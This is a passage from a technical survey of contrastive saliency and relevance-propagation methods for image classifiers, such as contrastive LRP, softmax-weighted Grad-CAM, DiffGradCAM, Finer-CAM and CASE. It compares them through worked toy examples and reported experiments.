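An invented photo has a zebra in its left half and an elephant in its right half. Just below the output, three units respond to stripes, a trunk and legs, and each has an activation of 1. The network knows three classes, and a teapot's spout looks slightly like a trunk to it:

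| Class | Weight on stripes | Weight on trunk | Weight on legs | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 4 | −2 | 4 | 6 | 0.730 |
| Elephant | −3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0.268 |
| Teapot | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.002 |

Under the $z^+$-rule, the zebra output splits its relevance equally between stripes and legs, the elephant output splits its own between trunk and legs, and the teapot output sends all of its relevance to the trunk. The lower layers mix heavily, so the stripes unit sends 55% of its relevance to the left half of the photo and 45% to the right, the trunk unit sends 45% to the left and 55% to the right, and the legs unit sends half to each side.

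The next table shows the result for the target "zebra". All relevance values below the output are divided by the relevance that the target starts with, so that the methods can be compared:

| Method | Signal at the output | Stripes | Trunk | Legs | Zebra half | Elephant half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain $z^+$-rule | zebra 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | zebra 1, non-zebra −1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.075 | −0.075 |
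| CLRP1 | zebra 6, elephant −3, teapot −3 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.063 | −0.063 |
| CLRP2 | zebra 6, non-zebra −6 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.075 | −0.075 |
| Softmax-Gradient LRP | zebra 0.197, elephant −0.196, teapot −0.001 | 0.5 | −0.503 | 0.003 | 0.050 | −0.050 |

The plain map covers the zebra and the elephant almost equally. Once the negative values are removed, every contrastive map covers only the zebra half, but the methods differ in how much of the legs' relevance they keep. Softmax-Gradient LRP removes almost all of it because the elephant has legs too. CLRP1 removes half, since half of the penalty goes to the teapot, which has no legs. The two methods that use a sign-flipped output keep it in full, because legs are never evidence against a zebra. These differences are not visible in the finished maps, so a test that only checks whether a map marks the right animal cannot show which method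 removes shared features.

### Pointing and masking experiments

The published experiments mostly ask whether a map marks the right object, and they used convolutional networks that are now old. Zhang and colleagues invented a test called the pointing game, in which a map scores a hit if its highest point lies on an object of the target class. They used 4,952 photos from PASCAL VOC07 and 40,137 from COCO, two datasets with several objects in many photos. The table gives the percentage of hits on a difficult subset, where the target covers less than a quarter of the photo and at least one other class is present:

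| Network | VOC07, plain | VOC07, contrastive | COCO, plain | COCO, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-S | 52.9 | 61.7 | 27.7 | 37.0 |
| VGG16 | 55.1 | 66.8 | 32.5 | 44.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 60.4 | 72.3 | 37.1 | 48.3 |

Always pointing at the centre scores 42.6 on VOC07 and 19.4 on COCO. The large, consistent gains from subtraction are the best evidence that it helps separate objects in different places. Subtraction also works better when both signals carry the same total relevance. When Zhang and colleagues left out the denominator of the $z^+$-rule, GoogLeNet's score fell from 72.3 to 41.6, and rescaling the two finished maps before subtraction raised it only to 58.1.

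Subtraction increased the error rate when the task was to draw a box around the main object in ImageNet photos. With GoogLeNet, the error rate was 38.7% for the plain map and 57.0% for the contrastive one. Zhang and colleagues explain that the contrastive map usually highlights only the most discriminative part of an object, so the box is too small. That narrower focus is useful to someone who wants to know what distinguishes a class from others.

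Gu and colleagues tested Contrastive LRP on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photos by covering a 9-by-9-pixel patch around the highest point of each map and measuring how far the output for the correct class fell. On AlexNet the average drop was 0.162 for plain relevance propagation and 0.209 and 0.203 for the two contrastive versions, CLRP1 and CLRP2. On VGG16 the three were nearly equal, at 0.371, 0.384 and 0.391. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that passes back only positive signals, reached 0.448 on VGG16, although Gu and colleagues consider it unable to tell classes apart. A method can evidently do well on this test by finding the most conspicuous part of the photo. In their variant of the pointing game, both contrastive versions clearly beat plain relevance propagation.

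Iwana and colleagues noticed this weakness and added a better test. They made maps for both the correct class and the class that VGG16 ranked second, which often belongs to another object in the photo, and covered patches of up to 9 by 9 pixels. They published the results as curves rather than numbers. Softmax-Gradient LRP lowered the second class's probability most at every patch size, followed by CLRP1. The probability rose with plain relevance propagation, presumably because the patch covered the main object instead. For the correct class, Softmax-Gradient LRP beat the other relevance methods, but Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, did slightly better with the larger patches.

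The test may favour Softmax-Gradient LRP somewhat, since it measures a change in probability and the method starts from the derivative of that probability. Iwana and colleagues also found that the method produced poor maps when the target filled the whole photo or was only a minor part of it, as with "chocolate sauce", which the other classes overwhelmed.

### Maps for classes that are absent

In all these tests the target class is normally in the photo or at least plausible. Selvaraju and colleagues remark that when the network predicts a class that is not in the photo, contrastive excitation backpropagation highlights arbitrary regions, such as a zebra in a map for "bird". The original pointing game does not penalise such errors.

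The modified pointing game uses the network's top five predictions, and a class is rejected if its map's peak is below a threshold. With GoogLeNet on COCO, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and contrastive excitation backpropagation 60.30%. The gap may partly reflect scale. Excitation backpropagation always starts with a relevance of 1, however low the class's score, so the height of the peak is a poor indicator of whether the class is present.

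The toy network shows how such a map arises. For "teapot", contrastive excitation backpropagation gives the trunk unit a relevance of 1 and the legs unit −1, which become 0.05 in the elephant half and −0.05 in the zebra half. After clipping, the map highlights the elephant for "teapot" two thirds as strongly as it highlights the zebra for "zebra". The two opposing signals have equal totals, so their difference sums to zero and must be positive somewhere unless it is zero everywhere. Zhang and colleagues mention this guarantee as a property of their formulation, but it is a drawback when the class is absent.

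Softmax-Gradient LRP also marks the elephant for "teapot", but about 90 times more faintly than it marks the zebra for "zebra", because the teapot's probability is so low. Rescaling each map to full brightness hides this difference. Even without rescaling, a faint map doesn't reliably indicate a low class probability, since the factor $p_c(1-p_c)$ is also tiny when the network is almost certain that the class is present.

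### Whether subtraction escapes the convergence proof

Sixt and colleagues concluded that neither of the earlier contrastive methods solves the convergence problem. They accept that contrastive excitation backpropagation makes maps more sensitive to the class, but argue that the effect would vanish if the network had more fully connected layers. In their view, contrastive LRP yields something like the tiny difference between their cat and dog maps. The same argument applies to Softmax-Gradient LRP, which changes the signal at the output but not the layers below.

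The proof also helps explain why subtraction works as well as it does. The $z^+$-rule keeps the total relevance constant, so in the rank-1 limit all entries of $\gamma$ are equal and $\gamma^\top v$ is proportional to the sum of the starting values, which is zero for a contrastive signal. The part of the map that all classes share therefore cancels exactly, leaving only the part that has not yet converged, which rescaling makes visible. In the toy example this remainder was between 0.05 and 0.075.

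The network determines what the remainder can show. In convolutional layers, relevance at distant positions mixes slowly, so differences in position should survive longer than differences in detail. Sixt and colleagues observed this in a hybrid that uses the basic rule for VGG-16's fully connected layers and a converging rule for its convolutional layers. The output could brighten or dim whole regions of the map but could not bring out different details within them. On ResNet-50, the hybrid did not prevent convergence across the whole image.

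If contrastive maps behave in the same way, they should separate a zebra from an elephant beside it but do much worse when the classes are two dog breeds that could both describe the same animal. Gu and colleagues do report that their maps for similar classes remain similar, and they leave finer distinctions to future work. Iwana and colleagues say that their method works better than CLRP1 on datasets with many similar classes, such as ImageNet with its 60 or so kinds of bird, but their evidence is a few example images.

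Of the methods with modified propagation rules that Sixt and colleagues studied, only DeepLIFT passed all their tests. It propagates differences from a reference image and lets positive and negative relevance affect each other in every layer. When they blocked this interaction, DeepLIFT converged like the others. This suggests that a lasting fix has to preserve negative relevance through every layer, not just introduce it at the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still lists modified propagation rules among the choices that commonly lead to failed sanity checks.

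### Transformers

Recent work on relevance propagation has largely moved to transformers, where the rules must also cover attention, the mechanism by which image patches exchange information. Eshghi and colleagues describe methods that carry relevance through attention layers and the connections that bypass them, and produce a map for a chosen class. These methods are designed to keep total relevance constant. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds the relevance that flows to positional encodings, which represent each patch's position. This improved results on one perturbation test for the predicted class by an average of 3.97 points across three model sizes. These methods change how relevance moves through the network, which does not by itself remove features that two classes share.

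Eriksson and colleagues tried subtraction on a vision transformer using a related technique called attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers after weighting each by the gradient of the target logit. They replaced that gradient with the softmax-weighted contrastive one. On a photo with pad thai and rice, which had similar probabilities, the plain maps already highlighted the noodles for one class and the rice for the other, and the contrastive maps showed finer detail. On a photo with sushi and ramen, where one class dominated and many others had probabilities around 0.05, the contrastive maps looked much like the plain ones. The weight was spread over so many rivals that the average subtracted gradient probably resembled none of them closely.

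A transformer method that propagates relevance linearly could just as well start from the signed values that Softmax-Gradient LRP uses. Sixt and colleagues' comparison with a random class would be a quick first check, because if a method's maps barely change with the class, subtracting rival classes at the output leaves little to display.

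## Subtracting rival gradients in saliency and class activation maps

Unlike maps made with the $z^+$-rule, which look nearly the same for every class, gradient maps differ between classes, so subtracting rival classes' maps can leave more class-specific detail. Since 2020 several groups have added this subtraction to Grad-CAM and similar methods. Their versions differ in which rival classes they subtract and how much of each.

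### Why P rather than Q?

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) lets the user choose the class to compare against. Its contrastive Grad-CAM takes a photo that the network assigns to class P and the user's chosen class, Q.

1. Compute the loss that the network would incur in training if the correct answer were Q. For a classifier this is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_Q$.
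2. Send the gradient of this loss back to the last convolutional layer.
3. Average the gradient over the cells of each feature map, use the averages as weights and add up the weighted maps, as in Grad-CAM.

In training, this gradient shows how the network would have to change to answer Q. Prabhushankar and colleagues treat that change as the contrast between the two classes. The formula for the softmax gradient reveals what the method subtracts:

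$$\nabla(-\log p_Q) = \sum_k p_k \nabla y_k - \nabla y_Q$$

If the network is almost certain of P, the sum is close to $\nabla y_P$, and the result is close to $\nabla y_P - \nabla y_Q$, which is a contrastive gradient with all the weight on Q.

The toy classifier from earlier sections has the gradients (2, 3, 0) for A, (0, 3, 2) for B and (0, 0, 1) for C. At the input (1, 1, 0), "A rather than B" gives about (1.75, −0.02, −1.76), so the value for the second input, which A and B share, falls to almost zero. "A rather than C" gives about (1.75, 2.98, −0.76), where the second input keeps almost its full strength because C doesn't use it.

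The user can also choose the predicted class, P, as the foil. The formula then gives the negative gradient of $\log p_P$, and the map shows what keeps the probability of P below 1. In a photo of a bullmastiff and a cat that VGG-16 classified as a bullmastiff, this map highlighted the cat.

On ImageNet, most foils produce maps that highlight the same region. Prabhushankar and colleagues computed all 999 contrastive maps for the bullmastiff photo and report that the maps for unrelated classes, such as golf ball or minibus, all highlight the dog's face. Closely related classes are more informative. When the foil for a convertible was a coupé, the map highlighted the roof, and for a "no right turn" sign it highlighted the place where the bottom of the arrow was missing. The evidence is a set of example pictures, without measurements.

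They also applied the method to a network that rates image quality with a single number, using as the loss the squared error $(P-Q)^2$ between the predicted score $P$ and the contrasting score $Q$. For a compressed picture of a lighthouse that scored 0.58, the map for "rather than 0.75" covered the lighthouse, and the map for "rather than 1" also covered the cliff and part of the sky. But the gradient of this loss is $2(P-Q)\nabla P$. The network has no second output to subtract, so changing $Q$ only rescales the gradient at each place in the image or flips its sign. The gradient is about 2.5 times larger for $Q=1$ than for $Q=0.75$, and the maps were not rescaled, so this difference alone could make the second map look wider.

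### Letting the probabilities choose the rivals

A photo often has several plausible classes, and the user may not know which one to name. Wang and Wang use all of them, weighted by the softmax. If $\phi^c$ is the map that some method produces for the logit of class $c$, their contrastive map is

$$\phi^c_{\text{contrast}} = \phi^c - \sum_{j \neq c} w_j\, \phi^j, \qquad w_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_c}$$

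Computing this directly requires one map for every class. But plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and Grad-CAM without its final rectification are all linear in the gradient passed back from the output, so the weighted sum of maps equals, up to a positive factor, the map computed from the target's probability instead of its logit. That map requires only one backward pass, and existing software can compute it.

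Wang and Wang extend the argument to integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from a blank image to the photo and multiplies the average by the change in each pixel. They cite a proof that for ReLU networks without bias terms, integrated gradients equal the gradient times the input. This holds for logits but not for probabilities, because the rival weights change along the line. They start out equal, since such a network has all logits at zero for a blank image. In the toy classifier at (1, 1, 0), the shared input gets 7% of the score of the input that only A uses when the gradient of A's probability is multiplied by the input, and 36% with integrated gradients from a blank input.

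In the albatross example, the plain maps for albatross and fulmar both covered the bird, but the contrastive maps separated the two classes. Blurring the negative regions of the contrastive albatross map raised the probability of albatross from 0.221 to 0.835 and lowered that of northern fulmar from 0.731 to 0.002. Blurring the negative regions of the contrastive fulmar map raised the probability of fulmar to 0.962.

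Wang and Wang then ran a larger version of this test on five datasets of closely related classes. They used VGG-16 and only those photos on which the runner-up had a probability above 0.1. For each of the two leading classes they kept either the positive or the negative regions of the map and removed the rest by blurring it, setting it to zero or filling it with the average colour. They measured the relative probability of each class, $e^{y_1}/(e^{y_1}+e^{y_2})$ for the leader and the remainder for the runner-up. The table shows the runner-up's average relative probability with Grad-CAM and blurring:

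| Dataset | Whole photo | Positive regions kept, plain | Positive regions kept, contrastive | Negative regions kept, plain | Negative regions kept, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Aircraft | 0.307 | 0.617 | 0.826 | 0.352 | 0.145 |
| Food | 0.286 | 0.669 | 0.888 | 0.317 | 0.085 |
| Flowers | 0.285 | 0.539 | 0.805 | 0.369 | 0.110 |
| Cars | 0.279 | 0.552 | 0.830 | 0.405 | 0.102 |

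If a map's signs are right, keeping only its positive regions should raise the number, and keeping only its negative regions should lower it. Keeping only the negative regions of the plain maps did not lower the number on any of the five datasets. On birds, those regions helped the runner-up slightly more than the positive regions did. The contrastive maps met both conditions on all five datasets. The other two ways of removing regions gave the same pattern.

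The contrastive maps for the two leading classes also look like photographic negatives of each other, largely because probabilities sum to one. The gradients of those probabilities therefore sum to zero over all classes, and so do the unrectified Grad-CAM maps made from them. If two classes hold nearly all the probability, one map must be almost the reverse of the other.

Subtracting only the strongest rival makes the maps for the two leading classes exact opposites, and neither map reflects the third class. In an example from Wang and Wang, a bird's head counted towards both the leading class, groove-billed ani, and the third, shiny cowbird. The softmax-weighted maps showed that it counted more towards the cowbird, but the strongest-rival maps did not show this. Wang and Wang also acknowledge that, in general, maps made with subtraction locate objects less well than maps made from logits.

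### What a reproduction confirmed

Eriksson and colleagues rewrote the experiments from scratch, because the paper did not link to any code, and confirmed the main numerical results. On bird photos, keeping the positive regions of the runner-up's contrastive map raised the runner-up's relative probability from 0.288 to 0.759, and keeping the negative regions lowered it to 0.199. With plain maps, the figures were 0.461 and 0.402. The team removed the same number of pixels for both kinds of map, so the contrastive maps' advantage does not come from covering more or less of the photo.

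Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce the look of Wang and Wang's heatmaps. Their negative regions were much larger than those in the original pictures. Wang and Wang had reported that plain maps have far more positive than negative area, but Eriksson and colleagues found the opposite in every photo they displayed. They suspect the two groups drew the maps differently, but the original paper doesn't describe that step. Because of this discrepancy, the size of a coloured region is a poor basis for conclusions about either method.

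The reproduction also uncovered several errors:

- The test that nudges every pixel had used a limit of 0.003, as Wang and Wang confirmed when asked, and not the 0.001 stated in the paper.
- The printed equation for keeping pixels within that limit is wrong. Because the test takes $n$ steps of one $n$th of the limit each, no pixel could have moved too far anyway, but some could have ended up slightly outside the valid range.
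- The bird in the albatross example carries the wrong label. The blurring results for that photo do not depend on the label, since they compare the network's own probabilities.

Eriksson and colleagues added two methods. XGradCAM, which weights the gradient in each cell by that cell's share of the feature map's activation, gave results close to Grad-CAM's and slightly better ones for the runner-up, at 0.785 and 0.169. FullGrad combines gradient maps from all layers. Without its usual absolute values, its maps were negative everywhere and became usable only after rescaling. For a vision transformer, Grad-CAM mostly gave nonsense with or without subtracting rivals, and the few good examples came from layers picked by hand for each image.

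Their most useful addition was a test on photos with one dominant class, which Wang and Wang had left out. On bird photos where the second most likely class had a probability below 0.1, the plain and contrastive maps looked the same. The top class had a relative probability of 0.985 on the whole photos. Keeping only the positive regions gave 0.981 with the plain map and 0.979 with the contrastive map, while keeping only the negative regions gave 0.442 and 0.351, respectively.

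They offer three reasons. The first is that the softmax gradient vanishes as the target's probability approaches 1, but this cannot explain the result, because it shrinks the whole gradient without changing its direction. The second is that the rivals' maps cancel when many improbable classes share the remaining probability. This is plausible, though it would not apply if a single rival held most of that probability, however small the total. The third is based on gradients measured on 1,000 ImageNet photos, which showed that the gradient of a logit grows as the logit rises. They estimate that a dominant class's map is three to four times as strong as the others, so subtracting a weighted average of the others has little effect.

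One proposal is to scale all the maps to the same strength before subtracting. This would give the rival classes more weight, but it would break the equivalence with the probability. It would also remove shift invariance, because a term common to all classes no longer cancels once each map is multiplied by a different factor.

Eriksson and colleagues also call the results of both experiments expected, since a method that starts from the probability should do well in tests that measure probability. This criticism of the pixel-nudging test is fair, because the outcome mostly follows from calculus. But blurring half a photo is a large change, and a gradient could easily fail to predict its effect, so the blurring experiments are stronger evidence. They cover only photos on which the network was undecided, however.

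### DiffGradCAM and its three baselines

Piland and colleagues arrive at nearly the same method from a concern about manipulated networks. DiffGradCAM replaces the target logit in Grad-CAM with a difference,

$$\Delta^c = y_c - \beta$$

where the baseline $\beta$ summarises the logits of the other $K-1$ classes. They define three baselines:

$$\beta_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq c} y_j, \qquad \beta_{\max} = \max_{j \neq c} y_j, \qquad \beta_{\text{LSE}} = \log\Big(\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq c} e^{y_j}\Big)$$

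The mean baseline weights all rivals equally, and the maximum puts all the weight on the strongest rival. The log-sum-exp (LSE) baseline differs from the log-sum-exp term in the target's log-odds only by the constant $\log(K-1)$, whose gradient is zero. Subtracting this baseline therefore gives the contrastive gradient with softmax weights.

It follows that the LSE version of DiffGradCAM and Grad-CAM computed from the target's probability give the same map after normalisation. Let $\alpha_k$ be the weight that the LSE version assigns to feature map $A^k$. The gradient of the probability is $p_c(1-p_c)$ times as long, so its weights are $p_c(1-p_c)\,\alpha_k$. A positive factor passes unchanged through the sum and through the ReLU:

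$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k p_c(1-p_c)\,\alpha_k A^k\Big) = p_c(1-p_c)\;\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Piland and colleagues rescale every map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, which removes the factor.

For example, the three inputs of the toy classifier can serve as three feature maps, each active in a different cell. At (1, 1, 0), ignoring the constant $1/Z$, the LSE version gives the three cells the values 2, 0.14 and 0, and the probability version gives them 0.218, 0.0155 and 0. Both normalise to 1, 0.07 and 0. Wang and Wang's contrastive Grad-CAM is the same map without the ReLU, so their blurring results are also relevant to this version of DiffGradCAM.

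The equality can fail in floating-point arithmetic. In 32-bit precision, a probability above about 0.99999997 rounds to exactly 1, so the factor $1-p_c$ on the target logit becomes zero. The tiny terms for the rivals remain, and after normalisation the map shows only where the rivals lose support and omits the target's own gradient. The LSE version avoids this because it never computes $1-p_c$.

The argument also doesn't cover Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that gives each cell its own coefficient. Cai (2025) notes in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* that Grad-CAM++ approximates higher derivatives with the squares and cubes of the gradient. Multiplying the gradient by a factor below one shrinks its cube more than its square, so the factor can change the map's shape as well as its brightness.

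Piland and colleagues compared DiffGradCAM with Grad-CAM on 5,000 ImageNet photos and four networks. The table gives the mean squared difference between the normalised maps:

| Baseline | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Maximum | 0.0852 | 0.0858 | 0.0937 | 0.0307 |
| LSE | 0.0615 | 0.0656 | 0.0848 | 0.0059 |

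They count the match between the mean version and Grad-CAM as a success, since they want a replacement that behaves identically on unmanipulated networks and resists manipulation. But the match also means that shared features stay in the map, so the method fails someone who wants to see what separates a bullmastiff from a boxer. The LSE map on ConvNeXt is also close to Grad-CAM. This would follow if the network spread its leftover probability evenly over many classes, but they did not test this.

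The algebra explains the near-perfect match. With $g_k$ for the gradient of logit $k$ and $\bar g$ for the average over all $K$ classes,

$$g_c - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq c} g_j = \frac{K}{K-1}\,(g_c - \bar g)$$

Ordinary training tends to make $\bar g$ close to zero, and when it is, this differs from Grad-CAM only by a constant factor. Piland and colleagues give a different reason, writing that the true logit's gradient equals minus the sum of the other logits' gradients because the probabilities sum to one. That equality is exact for the gradients of probabilities but only tends to hold for logits.

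They recommend the mean for tasks with many classes because it varies least. Their proof assumes that the rival logits are independent draws from one distribution, so the average of 999 of them hardly fluctuates while the largest does. But the logits of real classes are not independent, since whatever raises the bullmastiff logit usually raises the boxer logit too. The mean is steady because it ignores which class is the close competitor, and a contrastive map depends on that information. With seven classes of real and fake irises, all three versions highlighted similar features.

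None of the three requires more computation than Grad-CAM. One map took about 50 milliseconds with either method, compared with 1,160 for Score-CAM, which tests each feature map separately.

### Subtracting part of a rival

*Finer-CAM* computes the class activation map from $y_c - \gamma\, y_d$, where $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ is an adjustable weight that sets the strength of the subtraction. At $\gamma = 0$ this is plain Grad-CAM, and larger values shift the map from the whole object to small details. The default $\gamma$ is 0.6, averaged over three similar classes, so each has a weight of 0.2.

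The choice of rival class changes which part of the image is highlighted. For a photo of an Andean siskin, plain Grad-CAM highlighted the yellow neck and chest. Three similar species also have yellow on the body, and comparing the siskin with each in turn moved the highlight to the wing, the head and the back.

The paper chose $\gamma$ by masking the 5% of pixels that the map marked most strongly and measuring how much more the target's probability fell than that of its most similar class. On photos of 525 bird species, this relative drop was 0.174 for Grad-CAM and 0.192 for the default setting. The drop was largest at $\gamma = 0.8$ and declined slightly at higher values. Subtracting only the runner-up gave 0.198, but the paper acknowledges that this setting directly optimises the measure. The gain is consistent across datasets but small.

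The subtraction has to come before the ReLU. Suppose a region has the value 2 in the target's unrectified map and −3 in the rival's. The difference is 5, because the region supports the target and also counts against the rival. If the ReLU acts on each map first, the rival's −3 becomes 0 and the difference is only 2.

When $\gamma$ is below 1, the weights no longer sum to one, and the method loses shift invariance. In the toy classifier, A minus 0.6 times B is (2, 1.2, −1.2). Adding $10x_3$ to every logit changes this to (2, 1.2, 2.8), so the third input looks like the strongest evidence for A.

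### CASE: projecting the rivals out

CASE (Contrastive Activation for Class-Sensitive Explanations), by Williamson and colleagues, automatically chooses the rival classes and how much to subtract. The method has six steps.

1. Classify a held-out set of photos and record the results in a confusion matrix. The entry in row $u$ and column $v$ counts how often the network mistook class $u$ for class $v$.
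2. For the target class $u$, take the $k$ classes with the highest counts in its row. The default is $k = 3$.
3. Compute the gradient of each of these logits with respect to the activations $A$ of a late layer, and average them to get $\bar\gamma$.
4. Compute the target gradient $\gamma_u$ and find how much of it points along $\bar\gamma$.
5. Remove that part:
$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle \gamma_u, \bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2 + \epsilon}\,\bar\gamma$$
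6. Multiply the activations by $\gamma_u^{\perp}$, add up the channels, set negative cells to zero and enlarge the map to the size of the photo.

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The result of step 5 is at a right angle to the average rival gradient.

If B is the only rival in the toy classifier, the inner product of A's gradient, (2, 3, 0), and B's, (0, 3, 2), is 9, and the squared length of B's gradient is 13. Subtracting 9/13 of B's gradient from A's gives about (2, 0.92, −1.38). The shared input falls from 3 to 0.92, which ranks it below the input that only A uses but does not remove it.

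The confusion matrix summarizes the network's errors over many photos, so the rivals are the same for every photo of a class, whereas softmax weights depend on the individual photo. If the network often mistakes bullmastiffs for boxers but gives similar probabilities to "bullmastiff" and "sofa" on one photo, CASE still removes "boxer" and not "sofa". This is useful for showing what distinguishes the breeds in general, and it keeps the rivals fixed when a small change to the image reorders the probabilities. It is less suitable for explaining why the two probabilities were close on that photo.

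Confusion counts can also be sparse. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photos per class, and an accurate network makes few mistakes per class. Williamson and colleagues warn that the confusion matrix may be unreliable when data are scarce or some classes are much more common than others. They found that using 1, 3, 5 or 10 rivals made little consistent difference to how much the maps for two classes overlapped or how far masking lowered the prediction. Each additional rival requires another backward pass.

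If the target gradient is nearly parallel to the average rival gradient, the projection leaves almost nothing, and rescaling the map would amplify noise. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps for remainders shorter than a millionth of the original gradient and found none. They also found none shorter than a ten-thousandth. These thresholds catch only extreme cases. At a cosine similarity of 0.9999, the remainder is still 1.4% as long as the original gradient, so it passes the check even though the projection has removed nearly all of the original signal.

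### Projection and subtraction compared

Projection and subtraction both take the target gradient and remove some multiple of the rival gradient. Full subtraction always removes it once. Projection removes whatever multiple leaves the rival's logit unchanged, to first order, when one moves in the resulting direction. For the toy classifier, which is linear, the changes are exact. The table gives them for a step of length 1, with B as the rival:

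| Direction | Gradient | Change in $y_A$ | Change in $y_B$ | Change in A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | (2, 3, 0) | +3.61 | +2.50 | +1.11 |
| A minus 0.6 B | (2, 1.2, −1.2) | +2.90 | +0.46 | +2.44 |
| Projection | (2, 0.92, −1.38) | +2.60 | 0 | +2.60 |
| A minus B | (2, 0, −2) | +1.41 | −1.41 | +2.83 |

Subtracting B's gradient from A's gives the direction that most increases A's lead over B, partly by lowering B's score. Projecting out B's gradient gives the direction that most increases A's score without changing B's. A region can therefore appear in a subtraction map only because it is evidence against B, which is appropriate for explaining "A rather than B" but misleading in a picture of A alone.

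Subtracting the rival gradient once still leaves the rival's score rising if the target gradient is much longer and points in a similar direction. Eriksson and colleagues describe this situation for photos with one dominant class. With a target gradient three times as long and a cosine similarity of 0.5, projection removes 1.5 times the rival gradient. Projection may therefore still work where the softmax-weighted maps looked like plain ones, though nobody seems to have tested this.

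With several rivals, projection keeps only their average score constant. If B and C are both rivals in the toy classifier, their average gradient is (0, 1.5, 1.5) and the projection is (2, 1.5, −1.5). A step of length 1 in this direction raises B by 0.51 and lowers C by 0.51. The projection still contains half of the input that A shares with B. Williamson and colleagues say CASE aims to find features that support the target and none of the rivals, but projecting away an average cannot guarantee that.

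Projection can strengthen a shared feature. In the invented zebra and elephant network of the previous section, the weights on stripes, trunk and legs were (4, −2, 4) for zebra and (−3, 4, 4) for elephant. Both classes have the same positive weight on legs, but their opposite weights on stripes and trunk make the inner product negative, at −4. Projection therefore adds a little of the elephant gradient instead of removing it, and gives about (3.71, −1.61, 4.39), in which the legs count for more than the stripes. Subtraction gives (7, −6, 0), which removes the legs.

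Projection is not shift invariant either. Adding $-3x_2$ to every logit of the toy classifier changes the gradients to (2, 0, 0) for A and (0, 0, 2) for B. These are at right angles, so the projection is (2, 0, 0). Adding $10x_3$ to the original logits instead gives a projection of about (2, 0.47, −0.12). The three classifiers make identical predictions, and subtracting B's gradient from A's gives (2, 0, −2) for all of them. The projections differ because adding the same term to every logit changes the angle between the gradients but not their difference.

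Subtracting the average logit of all classes first would make the projection independent of such shifts, but not necessarily better. In the toy classifier, it would give (1.09, 1.36, −0.64), where the shared input again has the largest value. With 1,000 classes and an average gradient close to zero, this step would probably change little.

The inner product also depends on the scale of each channel. In a ReLU network, one can triple a unit's output and divide its outgoing weights by three without changing the network's output. Rescaling the toy classifier's shared input this way changes the gradients to (2, 1, 0) for A and (0, 1, 2) for B, and the projection to (2, 0.8, −0.4). For the same example, the shared input now has the value 3, and its cell in the map rises from 0.92 to 2.4 and becomes the brightest. The rescaling does not change the maps from Grad-CAM or subtraction. Projecting the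 products of the gradients and activations, instead of the gradients alone, would remove the dependence on scale.

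## Comparing the classes pixel by pixel

Methods that subtract a competing class's gradient before forming the map use the same multiple of that gradient everywhere in the photo. Other methods make a separate map for each class, then compare the maps at every location. The strongest competing class can then vary by location, such as "boxer" on a dog's fur and "teapot" on the table beside it.

### Subtracting finished maps

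An invented photo shows a bullmastiff next to a teapot. The table gives the scores of four pixels in the maps for three classes, and all other pixels score zero. Each of the four pixels has the value 1, so the gradient equals the gradient times the input. The scores in each row add up to the class's logit.

| Class | Fur | Eye | Jowl | Spout | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullmastiff | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.80 |
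| Boxer | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.65 |
| Teapot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The target class is the bullmastiff. Its plain map is brightest on the fur and only third brightest on the jowl, although the fur supports the boxer slightly more than the bullmastiff.

Shimoda and Yanai (2016), in *Distinct Class-Specific Saliency Maps for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, wanted to assign every pixel of a photo to a class, using training photos that came only with a list of the objects in them. A classifier's maps can supply rough outlines for this, but the maps for two objects in the same photo tend to overlap. They therefore subtracted the maps of the other candidate classes from the target's map. If $H^c_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ in the map for class $c$, and $R$ is the set of candidate rivals, a subtraction that ignores negative differences has the form

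$$D^c_i = \sum_{j \in R} \max\big(H^c_i - H^j_i,\; 0\big)$$

With the boxer as the only candidate, the fur gets 0, the eye 0.05 and the jowl 0.20, so the jowl is now brightest. Adding the teapot as a candidate raises the fur to 0.40, the eye to 0.35 and the jowl to 0.40. The fur is bright again because it distinguishes a bullmastiff from a teapot, and the boxer's small lead on the fur cannot cancel this.

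*Fully Using Classifiers for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation with Modified Cues* (Sun, Tai and colleagues, 2019) also subtracts other classes' maps to separate objects more clearly, then keeps the pixels above 30% of the map's maximum as a starting point for training a segmentation network. With only the boxer subtracted, this cutoff would leave only the bullmastiff's jowl, far too little for an outline. The paper describes a similar conflict in training. Cats and dogs share fur, and cars and buses share wheels, so a network that highlights only what is unique to a class leaves out much of the object.

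Their dataset, PASCAL VOC 2012, has 20 object classes and does not distinguish breeds. About 64% of its 12,030 photos contain a single class, so if only the classes present are candidates, those photos have no competing class to subtract. Their experiments also test other steps of the system rather than the subtraction, so they give little evidence about closely related classes.

### Giving each pixel to one class

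Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, let the classes compete for each pixel. Their competitive gradient×input multiplies the gradient of every logit by the input, and keeps the target's score only where it beats the scores of all other classes:

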